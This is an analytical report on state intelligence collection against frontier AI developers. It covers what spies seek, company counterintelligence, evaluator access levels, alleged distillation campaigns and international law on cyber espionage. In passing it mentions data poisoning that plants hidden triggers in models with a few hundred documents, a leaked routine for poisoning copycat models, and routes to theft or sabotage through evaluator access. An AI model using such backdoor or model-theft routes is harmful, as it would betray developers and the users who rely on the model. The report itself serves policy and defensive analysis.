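# Norms restraining state intelligence collection against AI developers

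## What spies want from AI companies

Governments spy on companies as well as on each other, and the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have become prominent targets. A government might hold back from spying on them because of law, agreements between states, the loss of trust if an operation is exposed, the professional habits of the people it would have to use, or the prospect of punishment. None of these restraints originated with AI, and how far they limit spying on AI companies is an open question.

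A frontier AI developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models in existence. American examples include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and leading Chinese firms include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Training is the long and expensive computation in which a model learns from data. It produces a set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer.

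Intelligence collection means gathering information for a state without the holder's agreement to that use. The specific use matters because many states already have some access to AI companies through buying the models, testing them for safety, regulating or investing in the companies, or knowing people on the staff. A government tester who passes a company's results to a spy agency without the company's agreement has collected intelligence, even though the company gave the tester the results willingly.

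A trade secret is information that has commercial value because others do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Economic espionage is the theft of trade secrets by or for a foreign state. An employee who steals only to help a rival company commits a different offence.

### What there is to take

A model's weights are the obvious target. They are in effect a very large file, and a state that copied it would avoid the cost of training. For China the saving would be mostly in computing power. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to a July 2026 United Nations report cited by the Indian newspaper Mint. A stolen model still needs chips to run on, and it becomes outdated. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Andrew Lohn's April 2026 testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress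 on China, put Chinese models about half a year behind the leading American ones. On that estimate, copying the best American model would save China about six months, minus the time it took to put the copy to work.

Training methods keep their value longer, since a developer can apply them to every later model. They are also harder to steal, because much of the knowledge is in engineers' heads and has never been written down. Lohn, who leads a team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, draws a comparison with the machines that print the most advanced chips. A thief with the blueprints would struggle to build one and would then need decades of experience to keep it running. Collectors therefore target the people who have the knowledge. Lohn says the Chinese Communist Party has drawn AI researchers to China with recruitment schemes and has coerced others. He also expects more of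 this knowledge to become stealable, because companies that hand work to AI agents are putting what their staff know into a form that software can read.

Knowing what an unreleased model can do is also useful, even without the model itself. When Lohn testified, Anthropic was withholding Mythos, a model with unusual skill at finding flaws in software. Anyone can test a public model, but Lohn argued that the Chinese government would have to steal Mythos to learn what it could do. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September, after Lohn's testimony, Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, though he did not allege that anyone had used either against China. A security chief who believes this has a defensive reason to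 want a model's test results, even if he doesn't want to copy the model.

Models of this kind also give their developers lists of undisclosed software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker in and that have no fix while the software's maker doesn't know about them. Lohn says that the AI companies have a backlog of thousands, and that Anthropic had not released its full list because the volume had overwhelmed it. These lists may be the most immediately useful thing a spy agency could take from an AI company. The agency would need no chips or training run to use them, and could break into banks, ministries and power companies that have nothing to do with AI. Each flaw loses its value as users install the fix, but Lohn points out that many users take a long time to do so.

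Spies have long sought material for coercion, and customer data can supply it. Lohn observes that people tell AI systems things they would once have told only a therapist or a spouse, and that some systems now keep verbatim records of every exchange. Business customers feed in contracts, code and internal plans, so a break-in at one developer could expose the secrets of many other firms.

Finally, spies want to know what developers will release and when, how much money they have, what they sell to which ministry, and what they are telling their government about regulation and export controls. For this kind of intelligence, a person can matter more than any document. Nigel Inkster, a former director of operations at the British intelligence service MI6, told Mint that Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, would have been a Chinese target because he was close to President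 Trump and could influence policy on chip exports.

### Why the motive has grown, and why it is mixed

Lohn told the commission that until recently China had limited reasons to steal AI. That changed when the leading models began to offer a tactical advantage, above all in cybersecurity. In 2025 XBow, a company that uses AI to look for software flaws, beat every human competitor on a leaderboard for "bug bounties", the rewards firms pay for reporting flaws. Spies who break into an AI company that also holds a withheld model and a stock of undisclosed flaws could benefit within days. Stealing AI to help industry brings benefits more slowly, but in Lohn's view it both strengthens Chinese firms and weakens their American competitors.

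AI developers are also easier to spy on than defence contractors. Many are young companies with little experience of sophisticated espionage, and their business depends on giving very large numbers of people access to their technology.

Even so, Lohn calls China's incentives "mixed" and warns against assuming that Beijing wants what Washington wants. American companies are racing to build the most capable system whatever the cost, while Chinese companies, as he describes them, are competing for wide adoption with free models that are cheap to develop and good enough for most purposes. China blocks American AI services. In the week before the testimony, the US commerce secretary told the Senate that China had bought none of the American AI chips that looser export rules made available. Lohn suggests that the Party fears depending on technology that a foreign power could cut off in a crisis.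 It may also fear that the models have been tampered with. Researchers have shown that 250 planted documents are enough to give a model a hidden trigger, and code that leaked from Anthropic in spring 2026 contained a routine for poisoning models built to copy its product.

These are better reasons for refusing to buy American AI than for refusing to steal it, since nobody can cut off a stolen copy. Hidden triggers are a real worry for a thief who plans to run stolen weights, but they hardly matter to one who wants training methods, a list of software flaws or a report on what Mythos can do. So "mixed" seems the right word for the weights but too weak for the rest. Lohn himself says that China is "certainly taking active steps" to acquire the technology. He cites billions of dollars' worth of smuggled chips and the complaint by all three leading American developers that Chinese firms practise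 distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Shepard (2026) reports in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* that three US security agencies made the same charge against six Chinese companies in September, and that the Chinese embassy rejected it.

### Suspicion in both directions

China has long denied accusations of espionage and says that it is itself a victim of aggressive American spying. In a notice carried by the state-run Global Times in *Foreign spy agencies target China's core sectors, rare earths and AI*, its Ministry of State Security claimed that foreign agencies had spied on Chinese work in AI, advanced chips and rare earths and had used "every possible means" to obtain core technology. The notice named no company, operation or stolen item. Chen repeated the charge in general terms in September, saying that foreign intelligence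 services were using AI tools to gather China's trade secrets and citizens' private data, according to The New Indian Express' *China's spy chief warns 'hostile forces' using AI to threaten national security*.

Better evidence comes from the American side. Michael Ellis, the deputy director of the CIA, said in a September speech that the United States was expanding its spying on China and targeting Chinese companies in AI, biotechnology and advanced semiconductors. The Washington Post's account, published in Spanish by Infobae as *El Pentágono busca crear un programa de espionaje encubierto* (2026), treats the collection as long-standing and the public admission as unusual. China's commerce ministry protested and demanded an end to spying on Chinese companies, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Bericht über geheime Pentagon-Pläne*.

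The Post also described a Pentagon plan, not yet carried out, to send out officers posing as business people. The report relied on half a dozen unnamed sources, and the Pentagon denied that any such effort was under way. Ellis's statement deserves more weight than that report or the Chinese ministry's notice, because he is a senior official describing his own agency's priorities. It establishes that Chinese AI companies are among the CIA's priorities, but not what, if anything, the agency has taken from DeepSeek or Alibaba.

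American agencies probably want different things from Chinese AI companies than Chinese agencies want from American ones. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so an American agency can download those. The companies still keep secret how they train their models, where they get their chips, what they have not yet released and how they deal with their own government.

### What anyone has proved

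Few accusations of theft from AI developers have been proven. A San Francisco court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, after he took some 2,000 pages of confidential documents on the company's AI infrastructure. Most of the other prominent episodes of 2026 remain allegations. A former OpenAI engineer has pleaded not guilty to planting a recording device in an executive conference room. Chinese intelligence is suspected of recruiting a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, which China calls an unsubstantiated smear. None of these is a confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights.

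Jacob Coxon's claim that China already has spies in both OpenAI and Anthropic is further from being proven. Coxon worked for about three years on the early stages of model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about the dangers of AI. He made the claim on a podcast soon afterwards, and when the host asked how sure he was, he said "90%". Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro”* (2026) reports that he based the claim on people inside the companies talking about the matter, sometimes as a joke. He identified no spy and conceded that he was not a specialist in security procedures. Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, called the claim very irresponsible, according to World Journal's *Anthropic前研究員警告*.

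Coxon may be right, but his figure reflects how confident one former researcher feels, and he has offered nothing that would let anyone check it. Someone who knew only how much the companies hold and how many people they employ might guess the same. Loose talk of this kind also does harm. Researchers from China make up 38% of the top AI talent working in the United States, slightly more than the 37% who are American, according to a think-tank count that World Journal quotes. Coxon rejected suspicion by nationality and said he wanted no witch hunt, but he also predicted that a ban on Chinese citizens would probably come.

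His practical complaint was that the companies run no background checks on staff who handle what could be a "superweapon" technology. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that he wants mandatory checks, and perhaps hiring rules like those in aerospace. Anthropic says it vets its personnel strictly. The two claims seem to conflict, unless he and Anthropic mean different things by vetting.

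### The companies' defences

Anthropic announced in spring 2025 that it would sweep its offices for hidden surveillance devices, sort employees into clearance levels and train them to recognise "insider risk", as NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices* describes. By late 2026 the larger developers were hiring counterintelligence staff, people whose work is to detect and frustrate other services' spies. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, gives figures that Reuters compiled from the workforce tracker Revelio Labs:

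| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | not given | not given | 16 |

Most of the salaries are between $200,000 and $500,000. Revelio also says that firms have begun to advertise such roles more explicitly, which may account for some of the growth. The numbers measure how worried the companies are, but they are weak evidence of how much anyone has stolen from them.

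The recruits come mostly from the American government. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, sits on OpenAI's board, and an FBI veteran runs the company's corporate security. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA. Cohen has separately argued in *Foreign Affairs* that American intelligence agencies should, under certain conditions, pass stolen trade secrets to American technology firms. The government has not adopted his proposal.

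AI companies have also tightened security inside their offices. OpenAI screens off areas with "tented spaces" and turnstiles, Meta keeps its most advanced AI group in a building where even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit, and Anthropic has hired people from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles, in which they watch its staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the Financial Times investigation that reported these details.

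When Anthropic offered its shares to the public in November, it told investors that people "seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it and that it expected more of them. It added that state-backed actors and competitors might pressure staff after they joined. Companies list even unlikely risks in such filings, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes many of them, but Anthropic reported the use of false identities as something that had already happened. It did not say there who had sent the applicants.

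Catherine Marinis-Yaqub, a former CIA officer who now advises companies on security, thinks they "still have a long way to go", according to *Help wanted*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Better defences would make an operation harder, but they would help less against a state with the patience and staff to keep trying. One European intelligence agency estimates that around 600,000 people work for China on intelligence and security. Defences would help least against a government that the company has invited in as a customer, a regulator or a tester of its models.

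## When access becomes espionage

A government that a developer has given access can learn a great deal without breaking any rule. It misuses its access when three conditions are met: it received the access from the developer or under a law that binds the developer; the access was for a stated purpose, such as testing a model for safety; and it used the access to collect intelligence for some other purpose.

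This definition excludes break-ins, because an intruder has no authorized access to abuse. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, counts this among the thefts AI companies have already suffered (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026).

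Lawful sharing between agencies is a separate case. Toner describes small voluntary programmes at the National Security Agency (NSA) and at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing body, through which companies and officials exchange information about threats. If a company gives CAISI its test results on terms that let CAISI pass them to the NSA, the NSA gets only what the company agreed to share with it.

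A state may also learn whatever any user could learn. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that US government testers judged GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, the most capable model in cybersecurity among those with published weights. Anyone could have downloaded the model and run the same tests.

A state can use a model to spy without spying on the company that made it. The Korea Times' *China, Iran among countries that have used AI to aid spying* reports that Anthropic says it shut down state-sponsored operations from China, Iran and west Africa that used its model Claude to watch dissidents and minorities. A suspected Russian group used Claude against Ukrainian officials, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). These users broke Anthropic's rules,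 but they were after other people's secrets.

### The kinds of access a state can hold

Customers have the most common kind of access and usually the shallowest. A ministry that buys a model sees the model's answers to its questions, under the developer's terms of service. Vetted customers may get more. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which checks the identity of security researchers and then gives them models with fewer restrictions. A developer can search its logs for suspicious patterns, but this will be difficult when the customer uses a reseller or a false name.

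Third-party evaluators are outside bodies that test a model's capabilities or safety, often before its release. Some are government bodies. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and for an American developer it is part of a foreign government. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have let AISI and CAISI examine several versions of the filters that block dangerous requests, and have shared details such as known vulnerabilities. Those details would be valuable to a spy agency that wanted to use the models for hacking. Developers grant this access by contract and can record every test, but they cannot monitor what evaluators later tell their colleagues.

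Regulators mostly receive documents. Toner wants developers to disclose their test results, their reasons for believing their safety measures are sufficient, and data on how far AI has taken over their research. Some of this would go to the public and some only to the government or to auditors. She points out that these disclosures would include very little of what competitors want, such as training recipes. A foreign intelligence service would find much more of what it wants in them, because they show how far a company has got and how fast it is moving. A regulator's access comes from the law, so a company that grows suspicious cannot simply withdraw it. Once the documents are on a government's computers, only people inside that government are likely to notice who else receives them.

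A state investment fund learns about a company's finances and plans from the documents the company sends its shareholders. The company chooses what to send, but it has little way of knowing who else in that government reads it. A state-linked firm that hosts a developer's computers can learn far more. Hurel and her co-authors describe access to computing infrastructure as the hardest kind to detect and revoke. They also warn of side-channel attacks, in which a spy infers secrets from side effects of a computation, such as its timing or power use. They were writing about visiting evaluators, but the owner of a data centre is there all the time and may employ the people best placed to notice tampering.

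Companies give employees and contractors access to whatever their jobs require, and sometimes more. Security staff may spot a large download, but they are less likely to catch the theft of an idea. Toner says a secret about how to train a model may amount to a single sentence in an internal document or message.

Treaty inspectors do not yet visit AI companies. If states agreed to limit large training runs, inspectors might count a company's chips, read records of how it had used them and question its engineers. The company's home state would grant access, perhaps against the company's wishes. The state would probably also send escorts, so both it and the company could notice if an inspector asked about matters outside the inspection's scope.

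### What evaluators see

Researchers have studied evaluators' access more closely than the other kinds, partly because European rules now encourage such access. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. The code does not define how much is adequate, and Charnock and colleagues propose three levels.

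At Access Level 1 (AL1), evaluators ask the model questions and read its answers. They can also test versions from different stages of training, use a version without the usual safety training, read the model's written reasoning and switch off the filters. Ordinary customers get none of these extra options, so even the lowest level exposes a good deal. Evaluators at this level should have at least 20 business days, but AISI and the testing organisation Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

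AL2 lets evaluators train the model further on their own data and see the probability it assigns to each possible next word. Evaluators may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its design from those probabilities. AL3 gives them access to the model's internal calculations, full internal test reports and a detailed account of the training data. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried this level of access on a model whose weights were secret. Even at AL3, the weights can stay on the developer's servers while evaluators work on site or through a controlled connection.

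Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and think that companies can manage the risk with non-disclosure agreements, accounts that expire, escorts and records of who opened which file. Those measures would do a lot to stop evaluators from copying files, but little to stop them from remembering what they read. They concede that evaluators who work for several companies might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. An evaluator who deliberately passed know-how to a government would leave no more trace than one who spread it by accident.

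Hurel and colleagues use the same levels in their Access–Risk Matrix, which they built from three workshops in late 2025 and consultations that involved 39 experts in all. The matrix sets eight kinds of access against eight kinds of risk, although the text around it counts six kinds of access in one place and seven in another. A high rating means that the access is a main route for the attack, which would be much harder without it. A medium rating means that the access helps substantially, and a low one that it contributes only indirectly. Three of the risks matter most for intelligence collection:

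| What the evaluator can reach | Theft of the model | Reconstruction of how it was made | Access that outlasts permission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions and answers | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Model internals, to read | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Model internals, to change | Medium | Not rated | High |
| Settings and instructions | Not rated | Not rated | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | High | Not rated |
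| Test data and results | Not rated | Medium | Not rated |
| Connected tools and software | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | High |

Across all eight risks, the RUSI team considers the power to change a model's internals the most dangerous access, because an attacker could sabotage the model or plant a hidden trigger. The team ranks access to test results near the bottom, alongside ordinary questions and answers. That ranking suits a developer who worries about losing or damaging a model. A government that wants to know what an unreleased model can do would rank test results higher, since it could learn this directly from them.

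The study is also limited to evaluation companies and independent researchers, and excludes government regulators and law enforcement. State-sponsored groups appear as attackers who might exploit an evaluator's access. The study's ratings are therefore of little use for judging a state that has access of its own. The study describes them as indicative and open to revision. Google supported the project, and has its own interest in how much outsiders may see.

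In one of the study's examples, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The RUSI team classes this as accidental exposure. From then on, any intelligence service could have downloaded LLaMA without misusing access.

### The talkative tester and the frightened engineer

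Suppose a government tester tells a friend in the intelligence service over lunch, without handing over any document, that an unreleased model can break into a widely used operating system. Whether this is misuse depends first on what the company agreed to. If it let the testers share results with security officials, the conversation is lawful, however casual. If it agreed to testing only to decide whether to release the model, the tester has broken the terms. In that case, the state has misused its access once the intelligence service acts on the remark, for example by writing a report or sending the tester back with more questions. If the friend does nothing with the remark, the state has collected nothing, though the tester was still indiscreet.

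Loose wording in testing agreements makes it harder to judge when access becomes espionage. In 2025 the US government refocused CAISI on national security, and a company that agrees to testing "for national security" may have agreed to almost any use by an intelligence service. Hurel and colleagues recommend "purpose limitation", meaning that evaluators should ask only for the access their test requires, which reduces what a tester can learn. Developers who worry that testers will discuss results over lunch also need terms that say who may hear those results. Even then, they depend on the tester's professional habits, because nobody from the company is present at those conversations.

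Suppose a foreign security service visits the parents of an engineer at an AI company and makes clear that their safety depends on what the engineer sends home. The company gave the engineer access to do a job, and the state is now using that access to collect intelligence. This is also misuse of access, but the state is using the engineer's permission and has broken no promise of its own to the company. The engineer is a victim as well as a possible offender. According to Toner, the former Google engineer Linwei Ding in January became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the US Economic Espionage Act. A coerced colleague who copied files could face the same charges.

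Companies will find this kind of pressure hard to detect because it happens in another country and leaves nothing in the logs until the engineer acts. Toner told the Senate that state employment law may discourage the intensive vetting needed for a serious effort against insiders. She wants the law clarified, with protection for the foreign staff American AI companies depend on. An engineer who takes a new job back home and uses only general skills has not misused anything. If a security service arranged the move to obtain a former employer's confidential methods, the case would be much closer to that of the engineer acting under pressure.

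### Distillation

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is harder to classify because it is unclear whether the people doing it had any access they could misuse, and whether a state is involved.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of drawing over 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, as Fortune (2026) reported. An exchange is one request and the model's reply. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, extended the accusation to seven Chinese labs. It gave these totals for five of them:

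| Lab | Exchanges alleged | Period in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Anthropic says the other two used middlemen. It alleges that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax resold access to American models through a shell company, apparently to collect users' conversations.

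These figures are Anthropic's own, and they are poor measures of how much each lab learned because they cover different periods and the exchanges served different purposes. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly passed its customers' questions to Claude and showed them the answers as if its own model had written them, while keeping at least some for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already harvested. An earlier claim against Alibaba, of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, overlaps with the September total, so adding the two would count some exchanges twice.

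OpenAI has made a similar complaint. On 30 September it said it had broken up a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and traced a significant part of it to people linked to Moonshot, according to Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation. In October The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has independently published the server logs or training data that would settle the matter.

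*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes an interview with Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute. He dismissed the June claim against Alibaba as "technological hegemony anxiety" and called distillation a widely used technique. He is right that it is widely used, and Anthropic agrees that it is legitimate in itself. Anthropic objects to distillation done covertly, on an industrial scale and without permission.

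Whether the labs misused their access or never had legitimate access depends on how they got their accounts. A customer who signs up honestly and then trains a rival model on the answers has used permitted access for a forbidden purpose, which Toner describes as a breach of the terms of service. But Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and it says the labs usually came through proxy services that opened accounts with false identities and stolen cards. Anthropic never knowingly let those users in, so fraud is a better description than misuse of access. Some proxies used digital keys stolen from real customers, which is even closer to a break-in.

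Distillation probably explains only part of China's progress. Toner finds strong evidence that Chinese companies do it, but thinks it unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason they keep up. Distillation supplies training data for one part of a longer process and cannot copy a model outright, and Chinese engineers are also good at innovating. She testified in April, before Anthropic alleged more than nine times as many exchanges by Alibaba alone as it had counted for three labs in February. Anthropic also says its own research achieved significant gains from distillation with fewer exchanges than these labs collected. Toner's estimate of distillation's role may therefore now be too low, but the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the models improved. Measuring that would require comparing a Chinese model trained with the distilled data to the same model trained without it, and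 the labs are the ones who could do so.

Nobody has publicly shown that the Chinese state ran any of this. Anthropic attributes the campaigns to companies. In April, Toner urged the FBI and intelligence agencies to find out whether the companies were coordinating "with or without assistance from the government", so she evidently considered the question open.

Ordinary commerce could explain most of what Anthropic saw. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that sells American AI to professors, students, programmers and hobbyists in China, often at 70 to 90 percent below the official price. Some sellers keep their prices down by selling records of their customers' conversations to Chinese model makers, who can therefore buy training data without government help.

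Chinese agencies may still benefit. Anthropic argues that distilled capabilities end up in foreign military, intelligence and surveillance systems, and it has asked the US government to penalise the labs. But a state can benefit from copying that it did not order, and some of Anthropic's evidence suggests that the Chinese government was not supervising closely. Moonshot passed Claude requests from a user whom Anthropic believes to be affiliated with the Chinese military, and who had loaded footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military sites, to study one person's movements. DeepSeek passed on the work of engineers who were building a case-management system for a Chinese city's police. An intelligence service in charge of the operation would presumably have kept that material away from an American company.

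## What law and agreed norms forbid

Stealing secrets from an AI company is a crime in most places where it could happen. That does little to restrain foreign governments, because they routinely order their spies to break other countries' laws. A rule that restrained the governments themselves would have to come from international law or from a promise between governments.

### Peacetime espionage

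No general treaty forbids states from spying on each other in peacetime, and the traditional view is that espionage itself breaks no international rule, though particular methods might. For example, diplomats may not use their embassy as a base for espionage, so a trade attaché who recruits an engineer at an AI company as an informant puts his government in breach of diplomatic law.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 expert guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, extends this view to hacking. It says that peacetime cyber espionage "does not per se violate international law", although the method used might, according to an analysis on the legal website Just Security. By mid-2024 more than 30 states had published their views on the law of cyber operations, but most had not addressed espionage. Canada, New Zealand and the United States had, and argued that international law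 does not regulate intrusions that only gather information.

Terry (2024), in *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*, argues against the traditional view that a state violates another state's sovereignty when it hacks servers there without permission. Each state has exclusive authority over its own territory, so other states may not exercise power there without its consent. Hackers who copy files from a server act on the territory where the server stands, wherever they are themselves. Copying the files is an exercise of governmental power, since the local police would often need a court order to do the same.

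Terry adds that the rule on sovereignty has never required harm. A foreign aircraft violates the rule simply by crossing a border without permission. In 2023 American officials called a Chinese surveillance balloon "a clear violation of our sovereignty" without claiming that it had damaged anything. By this argument, copying files from a foreign server is unlawful unless states have created an exception for cyber espionage. Terry thinks too many states object for such an exception to exist.

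### One theft, three answers

Suppose a foreign state's hackers get into a developer's servers in the United States and copy the weights of its best model. They delete nothing, and the model keeps running. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) sorts governments into three camps by how they would treat such an intrusion. Kurosaki is a Japanese professor of international law who also chairs a study group for Japan's defence ministry.

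France and the African Union hold the position called "pure sovereignty". In their view, a foreign state breaks the law when its hackers enter servers without permission, and nobody has to show that copying the data did any harm.

Most Western governments and the Tallinn Manual take an "effects-based" view. Under this view, sovereignty is a binding rule, but an intrusion breaks it only if it causes physical damage, stops something from working or interferes with a task that belongs to government. The hackers did none of these. Training a commercial model is not a government task, even if ministries buy the product. The developer's government might argue that the intrusion had an effect if the company had to take its servers offline to search them, but that complaint would be about the disruption caused by the response, not the loss of the weights.

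Kurosaki puts the United Kingdom and the United States in an "operational latitude" camp, because both want to keep their agencies free to enter foreign networks. Britain does not accept sovereignty as a separate rule that a cyber operation can break. It relies on the ban on intervention, which forbids states from coercing each other in matters each may decide for itself. Copying an AI model's weights does not force a government to do anything, so this ban would not cover it.

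The United States has avoided committing itself, conceding in its 2021 statement only that a cyber operation might violate international law "in certain circumstances". Terry counts it among the states that judge cyber operations by their effects, but model weights are unprotected on either reading of the US position.

| Position | Main supporters | What makes an intrusion unlawful | Weights copied, nothing damaged |
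| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pure sovereignty | France, African Union | Entry without permission | Breach |
| Effects-based | Most Western states, Tallinn Manual | Damage, loss of function, interference with government tasks | No breach |
| Operational latitude | United Kingdom, United States | For Britain, coercion; the United States has not settled on a test | No clear breach |

Some lawyers would accept a lower threshold, where any harm more than trivial counts. Kurosaki suggests that a government's own export controls on model weights would then be evidence that losing the weights is serious. The Biden administration wrote the first such controls, and the Trump administration withdrew them in May 2025.

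Even the pure sovereignty position deals only with break-ins, so the law of sovereignty is least useful against the states that a developer has chosen to trust. If a government tester whom the company has let in opens files that the testing agreement does not cover, a lawyer could call that unauthorised access. But if he only repeats to an intelligence officer what the company showed him, nobody has entered a server without permission, and it is hard to see what rule of sovereignty his government has broken. The same is true of an engineer who carries a training method home in his head.

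The rule also protects states, not companies. The injured party is the state where the servers are located, which may not be the developer's home state. An American company that keeps its weights in a data centre abroad would depend on the host government to complain, or on an argument that the theft also injured the United States.

### What the victim may do about it

The dispute over sovereignty affects whether a victim state may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that international law permits in response to another state's unlawful act. If the theft broke no rule, the victim state may not take them. It may still expel diplomats or impose sanctions that breach none of its own obligations, which lawyers call retorsion. It may also plead necessity, but only in the face of a grave and imminent peril.

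Suppose the United States traced the stolen weights to a server in the thief's country and wanted to break in and delete them, shutting down whatever was running on the copy. On the effects-based view, the shutdown would violate sovereignty because it stops something from working. Only the law of countermeasures could excuse it, and the United States could not invoke that law because the theft did not breach international law.

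Britain would have more freedom to act, because it holds that neither the theft nor the deletion breaks a rule of sovereignty. Under the pure sovereignty view, both acts break one, and the victim could at least argue that the theft excuses the deletion.

A countermeasure must meet strict terms. Austria's official statement of April 2024 sets out the usual ones, and is reproduced in *National position of Austria (2024)* from CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre that hosted the work on the Tallinn Manual. A countermeasure must aim to make the responsible state stop and repair the injury. It must be proportionate and may not involve force. Unless the matter is urgent, the victim must first call on the other state to stop and then give notice of what it plans to do. Deleting stolen model weights fits these terms badly, because the victim would be repairing the injury itself instead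 of pressing the responsible state to do so. Suspending a trade concession that the victim owed that state would fit better.

The victim must also show that the theft was an act of state. If a company took the weights, the victim must show that the company acted on a government's instructions or under its direction or control. Nobody has publicly shown this for the Chinese labs accused of distillation.

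Allies could do little to help the injured state. Austria would let states that were not themselves injured take countermeasures only when the offender has breached a duty owed to the whole international community, as in aggression or genocide. Estonia argued in 2019 that allies should be free to join in countermeasures more widely, but France and Canada replied that state practice did not yet support this.

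### What the African Union and Austria committed themselves to

Kurosaki describes pure sovereignty as a "normative firewall" that lets a victim hold the intruder responsible and take countermeasures. The African Union declares in paragraph 16 of its position (CCDCOE, *Common position of the African Union (2024)*) that "any unauthorized access by a State" to computer infrastructure on foreign territory is unlawful, and it expressly rejects any minimum level of harm. The paragraph does not mention espionage, though Terry's summary implies that it does. It is still safe to infer that the rule covers cyber espionage, since a hacker cannot copy a file without accessing it.

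The African Union's position on remedies is much less settled. In paragraph 10 it reserves its view on "the legality of countermeasures", so it has called the theft unlawful without deciding whether the victim may retaliate in kind. In paragraph 15 it denies that a state may exercise enforcement authority on foreign soil in response to unlawful cyber activity from there, even if the enforcement does no harm. That would probably rule out a raid to delete stolen weights. The African Union's reason is that such powers would in practice belong to the strongest states. These terms make sense for governments that expect to be hacked and have little ability to hack back, but the United States would find them confining.

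Austria's statement is also weaker than Kurosaki's summary, which says that it extends the rule to industrial espionage. Austria writes only that cyber espionage, "including industrial cyber espionage against corporations", *may* also violate sovereignty. It firmly calls espionage a violation only in its example of a foreign ministry that discovers a spy in its network and has to shut the whole system down while it cleans up. Just Security considers even the hedged sentence about industrial espionage a clear departure from how states usually treat espionage, but points out that Austria gives no reason for it. A theft from a company's servers meets neither of the tests that Austria sets a few lines earlier, damage to territory and interference with government.

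### Whether the law is moving

Terry thinks copying data from foreign servers is already unlawful. Kurosaki claims only that customary law appears to be moving in that direction, and that AI may speed up the change. Customary law is unwritten and develops from what states do and what they believe the law requires. Governments have begun to treat model weights as security assets, and they will want legal protection for them. A rule that applies only when there is visible damage gives them little protection, since a model still works normally after its weights are stolen.

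Kurosaki points to a gap between what the United States does and what it will say about the law. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a declaration that now commits 24 signatories to protecting sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". An executive order of June 2026 directed federal agencies to prioritise the cyber defence of AI systems. These measures imply that stealing weights is wrong, but the United States has never stated the legal rule that would make it wrong. Kurosaki argues that it can no longer put off choosing a rule, though he does not argue that it must adopt pure sovereignty.

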